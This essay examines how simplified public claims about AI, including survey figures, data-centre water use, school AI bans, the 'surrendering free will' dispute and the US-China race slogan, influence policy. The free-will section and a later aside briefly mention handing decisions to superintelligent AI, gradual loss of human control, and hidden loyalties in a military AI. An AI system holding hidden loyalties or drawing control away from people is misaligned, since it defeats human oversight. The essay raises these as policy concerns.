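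Harari was careless with the evidence for one of his claims about AI, but the claim was roughly right. In March 2023 he and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that a survey had asked over 700 researchers about AI risk, and that half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Only about a fifth of the people in the survey had answered that question. But a survey of 2,778 researchers, published the next year, found that between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

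Harari defends simplification at the start of *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), arguing that most people are too busy with work and children to investigate the big questions, so somebody has to offer them clarity. That is a good reason to write simply, but it doesn't excuse getting the numbers wrong. His influence on policy has been limited. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none of them did.

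Academic critics can oversimplify too. Rehak argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) that popular stories about AI influence how governments regulate it, and that officials use "AI" so loosely that it can mean almost any software. The White House's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" is a good example. But Rehak also describes language models as parrots that recombine words statistically and cannot have real knowledge. Models have since proved new theorems, so a government that relied on this description would have prepared for less capable models.

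### Data centres and water

Two claims led many people to think AI uses a huge amount of water. The first is that each chatbot prompt uses a whole bottle. In the interview Bateman and Masley (2026), *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, the writer Andy Masley says that the researcher behind this figure no longer believes it, and that current models probably use about thirty times less. For a half-litre bottle, that would be about 17 millilitres. Sam Altman has put the figure at a fifteenth of a teaspoon, about fifty times smaller again, but he didn't say what he counted.

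The second claim, from Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI*, was that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the local population used. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, showed that this was out by a factor of about 1,000 and put the real figure at roughly 22% of the city's use. Hao thanked him publicly and said she would correct the book. WIRED (2025) noted that Google had still asked for more water than all the residents used, in a country that had been in drought for nearly 15 years.

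Willison (2025) quotes Masley's estimate that American data centres used about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023. The industry has grown quickly since then, and a national average doesn't measure the strain on a dry town. The Google data centre that used the most water in 2024 used about 2.7 million gallons a day, according to WIRED. That would supply 27,000 people if each used 100 gallons a day at home.

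**From claim to policy.** In 2026 the mayor of Lochbuie, a small town in Colorado, proposed a five-year ban on new AI data centres, and it passed easily. In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, Jeffrey (2026) argues that one large data centre can use as much water as the entire town, which is plausible for a place that size. She also mentions noise, pollution and the small number of permanent jobs, and writes that nearly 500 American cities, towns and counties have adopted or are considering similar measures. In *Coming to a county near you*, Aton (2026) reports that most of these measures are pauses while officials write standards.

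In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a pause on data centres. The pause applies to those that can use 50 megawatts or more. Brown's *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul mentioned electricity bills before natural resources, and that the state will consider making data centres pay more for power or supply their own. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) described a pause of up to a year. But Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline and lasts until the state finishes an environmental review.

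Neither Jeffrey nor Hochul relied on the bottle or on Hao's mistake. Public opposition doesn't seem to depend on them much either. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of adults opposed having an AI data centre nearby in March 2026, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. But when Gallup asked opponents why in April, only 18% mentioned water and 18% mentioned energy. If the two surveys are comparable, about one adult in eight opposed a data centre and gave water as a reason.

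The false numbers may have added to a general dislike of data centres, but we can't trace them to a particular law. WIRED suggests that many people complain about water because they don't think AI is worth any sacrifice. They accept the more than 400 gallons of water needed to produce a single burger because they want the burger. If this is right, correcting the figures won't change their minds.

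Some of these policies suit the problems they target better than others. New York's review covers the grid, water, air and nearby communities, and the state's pause gives officials time to complete it. Lochbuie's ban is a weaker tool because water supplies cross town boundaries. A developer soon proposed a data centre in neighbouring Brighton and withdrew only after residents there objected too. Charging all large users, including golf courses, the full cost of scarce water would address the problem more directly.

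Local bans on data centres give many communities some control over where companies build them. But they also protect companies that already have data centres, since newcomers have fewer places left to build. If the bans became common enough, they could strengthen the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

### AI in schools

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, *Education Week* reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

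Parents and school boards had heard confident claims for and against AI in education. In 2023 Sal Khan, who founded the online school Khan Academy, predicted that AI tutors could bring the biggest improvement ever in education. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that AI was rotting people's brains, although the researchers had asked journalists not to use that phrase.

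It is hard to show that such headlines led to the bans. Teachers had been marking AI-written homework for more than three years and could have reached the same view from experience. Neither side had much evidence, which is the more serious problem. According to *Education Week*, a Stanford review published in November found 1,686 papers on the subject, but only 52 (about 3%) could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did their work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

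These findings don't show that the districts were wrong. If nobody knows whether something helps children, a temporary ban is reasonable, and schools can lift it easily. New York City banned ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later, when the head of its schools said the ban was partly due to knee-jerk fear. But a ban on all uses stops students from using AI as a tutor as well as from having it write their essays. It also makes it harder to find out which policy is best. Los Angeles could let randomly chosen schools use AI for practice and compare their results with those of other schools.

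### "Surrendering" free will

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that AI leaders were clashing over surrendering human free will. It reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

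The word "surrender" covers several different decisions. A passenger in a self-driving car lets AI make life-critical decisions but can still choose the destination. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can switch it off. A country that irreversibly let AI write its laws would have given up something much more important. The useful questions are which decisions people delegate, who can overrule the AI, and whether people can take the power back. These questions have little to do with free will, which in philosophy means a person's ability to choose at all.

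The slogan also made it easy for Altman and Wang, who compete with Anthropic, to look good. They could promise to keep humans in charge without saying which humans or accepting any new rule, and they would technically keep that promise even if one chief executive controlled every AI system in the country.

By 5 December the quarrel hadn't led to any policy. Andy Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI five days after the Axios story, but his proposed compact is about oversight and independent checks, which governments had been discussing for years. The danger is that a future law might ban a dramatic surrender of control but fail to cover the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which happens without anyone deciding to give up control.

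### How the industry simplifies

Companies also simplify, and they can pay to repeat the message. When campaigners objected to how much water data centres use, an industry group replied that data centres used less than America's golf courses. WIRED reports that the country has 16,000 courses, each of which can use at least 100,000 gallons a day. Together that makes 1.6 billion gallons a day, over six times what data centres used in 2023. The industry's comparison is true, but it doesn't help a town decide whether its reservoir can supply another large user.

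In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with over $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI law, the RAISE Act. One advertisement attacked him for something unrelated to that law, his past work at Palantir, a software company that supplies immigration authorities. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation.

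Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, knows the theory behind such campaigns. In *Availability Cascades*, he calls Kuran and Sunstein's theory the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. He introduces it with a quotation about politicians who frighten people with imaginary dangers. But Kuran and Sunstein wrote that businesses start cascades too, for example by publicising a few enormous court awards when they want to limit lawsuits.

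**The race with China** is the industry's most effective simplification. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race for AI was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies couldn't rely on "fair use" of copyrighted work. OpenAI also wanted protection from state laws. Four months later the White House called its national AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

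America and China are competing, but the slogan isn't a good reason for choosing either of two opposite policies on chip sales, because it supports both. Amodei wants to stop China from buying advanced chips so that America stays ahead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that America should sell China chips so that Chinese developers keep depending on American technology.

Richard Ngo doubts that American and Chinese interests clash very deeply. He said on the Manifold podcast that the two countries aren't fighting over the same population or competing to colonise the world, though people could create a conflict by hyping it. He accepts that they might race anyway if they expected superintelligence to be quickly decisive.

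### Do politicians follow the public?

American voters are worried about AI itself, not only about data centres. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. Majorities in both parties told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, which counts against Amodei's fear that the issue would become polarised and therefore gridlocked.

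Federal policy hasn't followed these opinions closely. The White House has asked companies to police themselves and wants to override state AI laws. This fits a study of 1,779 policy questions by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), which found that average Americans had little influence on policy once the preferences of wealthy people and organised interests were taken into account. Later researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on most of these questions, and that when the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. Even on this more optimistic reading, majority support in polls doesn't guarantee a law.

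Local politicians have responded much faster. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, support for a local data centre fell from just under half of Americans to about 20% within six months. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* describes the projects as a scapegoat for both parties as energy prices rise. Town councillors meet angry residents in person and can refuse building permits, but they can't regulate frontier models. Aton adds that companies struggle to lobby hundreds of local governments at once.

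Public anger may therefore affect the decisions that voters can most easily influence, even if others matter more. For example, a town can block a data centre, but this does nothing about hidden loyalties in a military AI.

Ngo told Manifold that political will is going to build because people will keep getting more frightened, and that the biggest variable is its direction. He would support a pause in AI development if somebody could design one that handled so much power without inviting corruption, and he wishes more people would work on this.

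If Ngo is right, public voices that simplify AI affect what governments do more than whether they act. Frightened voters might support independent inspectors, or giving one agency control of all advanced AI. A campaigner who demands action without saying who should have the power leaves that choice to whoever has a plan ready.

### The case for simple messages

Democracies need simple messages because voters have little time and need a rough idea of what is at stake before they can tell politicians what they want. Specialists may also have their own interests or fail to notice how their work affects other people. The mayor who told Harvard's biologists to stop using abbreviations forced them to explain their experiments to the people who lived nearby.

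Sometimes the simple warning is right and the specialists are wrong. In 1989 a British expert committee judged it unlikely that people could catch BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle. The next year a minister fed his daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, while newspapers kept printing frightening stories. In 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and 178 people in Britain eventually died of it. An official inquiry later concluded that the government had been so anxious to avoid an overreaction that it reassured the public too much.

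People who said simply that AI would advance faster than the experts expected were also right about mathematics. Champion forecasters and AI specialists had thought AI was very unlikely to achieve a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

People remember the loud warnings that came true, so such cases don't show that loud warnings are usually right. Tetlock found that hedgehogs occasionally got remote possibilities right, such as civil war in Yugoslavia, but only by making many extreme predictions that failed. A society can still benefit from loud warnings if it responds in proportion to the risk. Suppose a warning has a 5% chance of being right, and the disaster would cost $10 billion. A pause that would prevent the disaster is worth up to $500 million, so a pause costing $200 million is a good precaution, but a permanent ban costing $2 billion is not.

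A simplification does little harm if the missing detail wouldn't change the decision. "Don't publish a model that can design a new plague" leaves out a lot of biology, but the biology wouldn't change the advice. The missing detail would change the decision for a town with a shrinking reservoir that relies on "Data centres use less water than golf courses", or for someone who relies on "a bottle of water per prompt" when deciding whether to use a chatbot.

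It also matters whether people can check a claim and whether the speaker corrects mistakes. Hao admitted her error within weeks, which is more than many industry campaigners do. But the companies make such errors more likely by keeping basic facts secret. A city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to keep a Google data centre's water use secret, claiming the figure was a trade secret. If every large data centre had to publish its water and electricity use, a mayor and a developer arguing about whether to build one would start from the same numbers.
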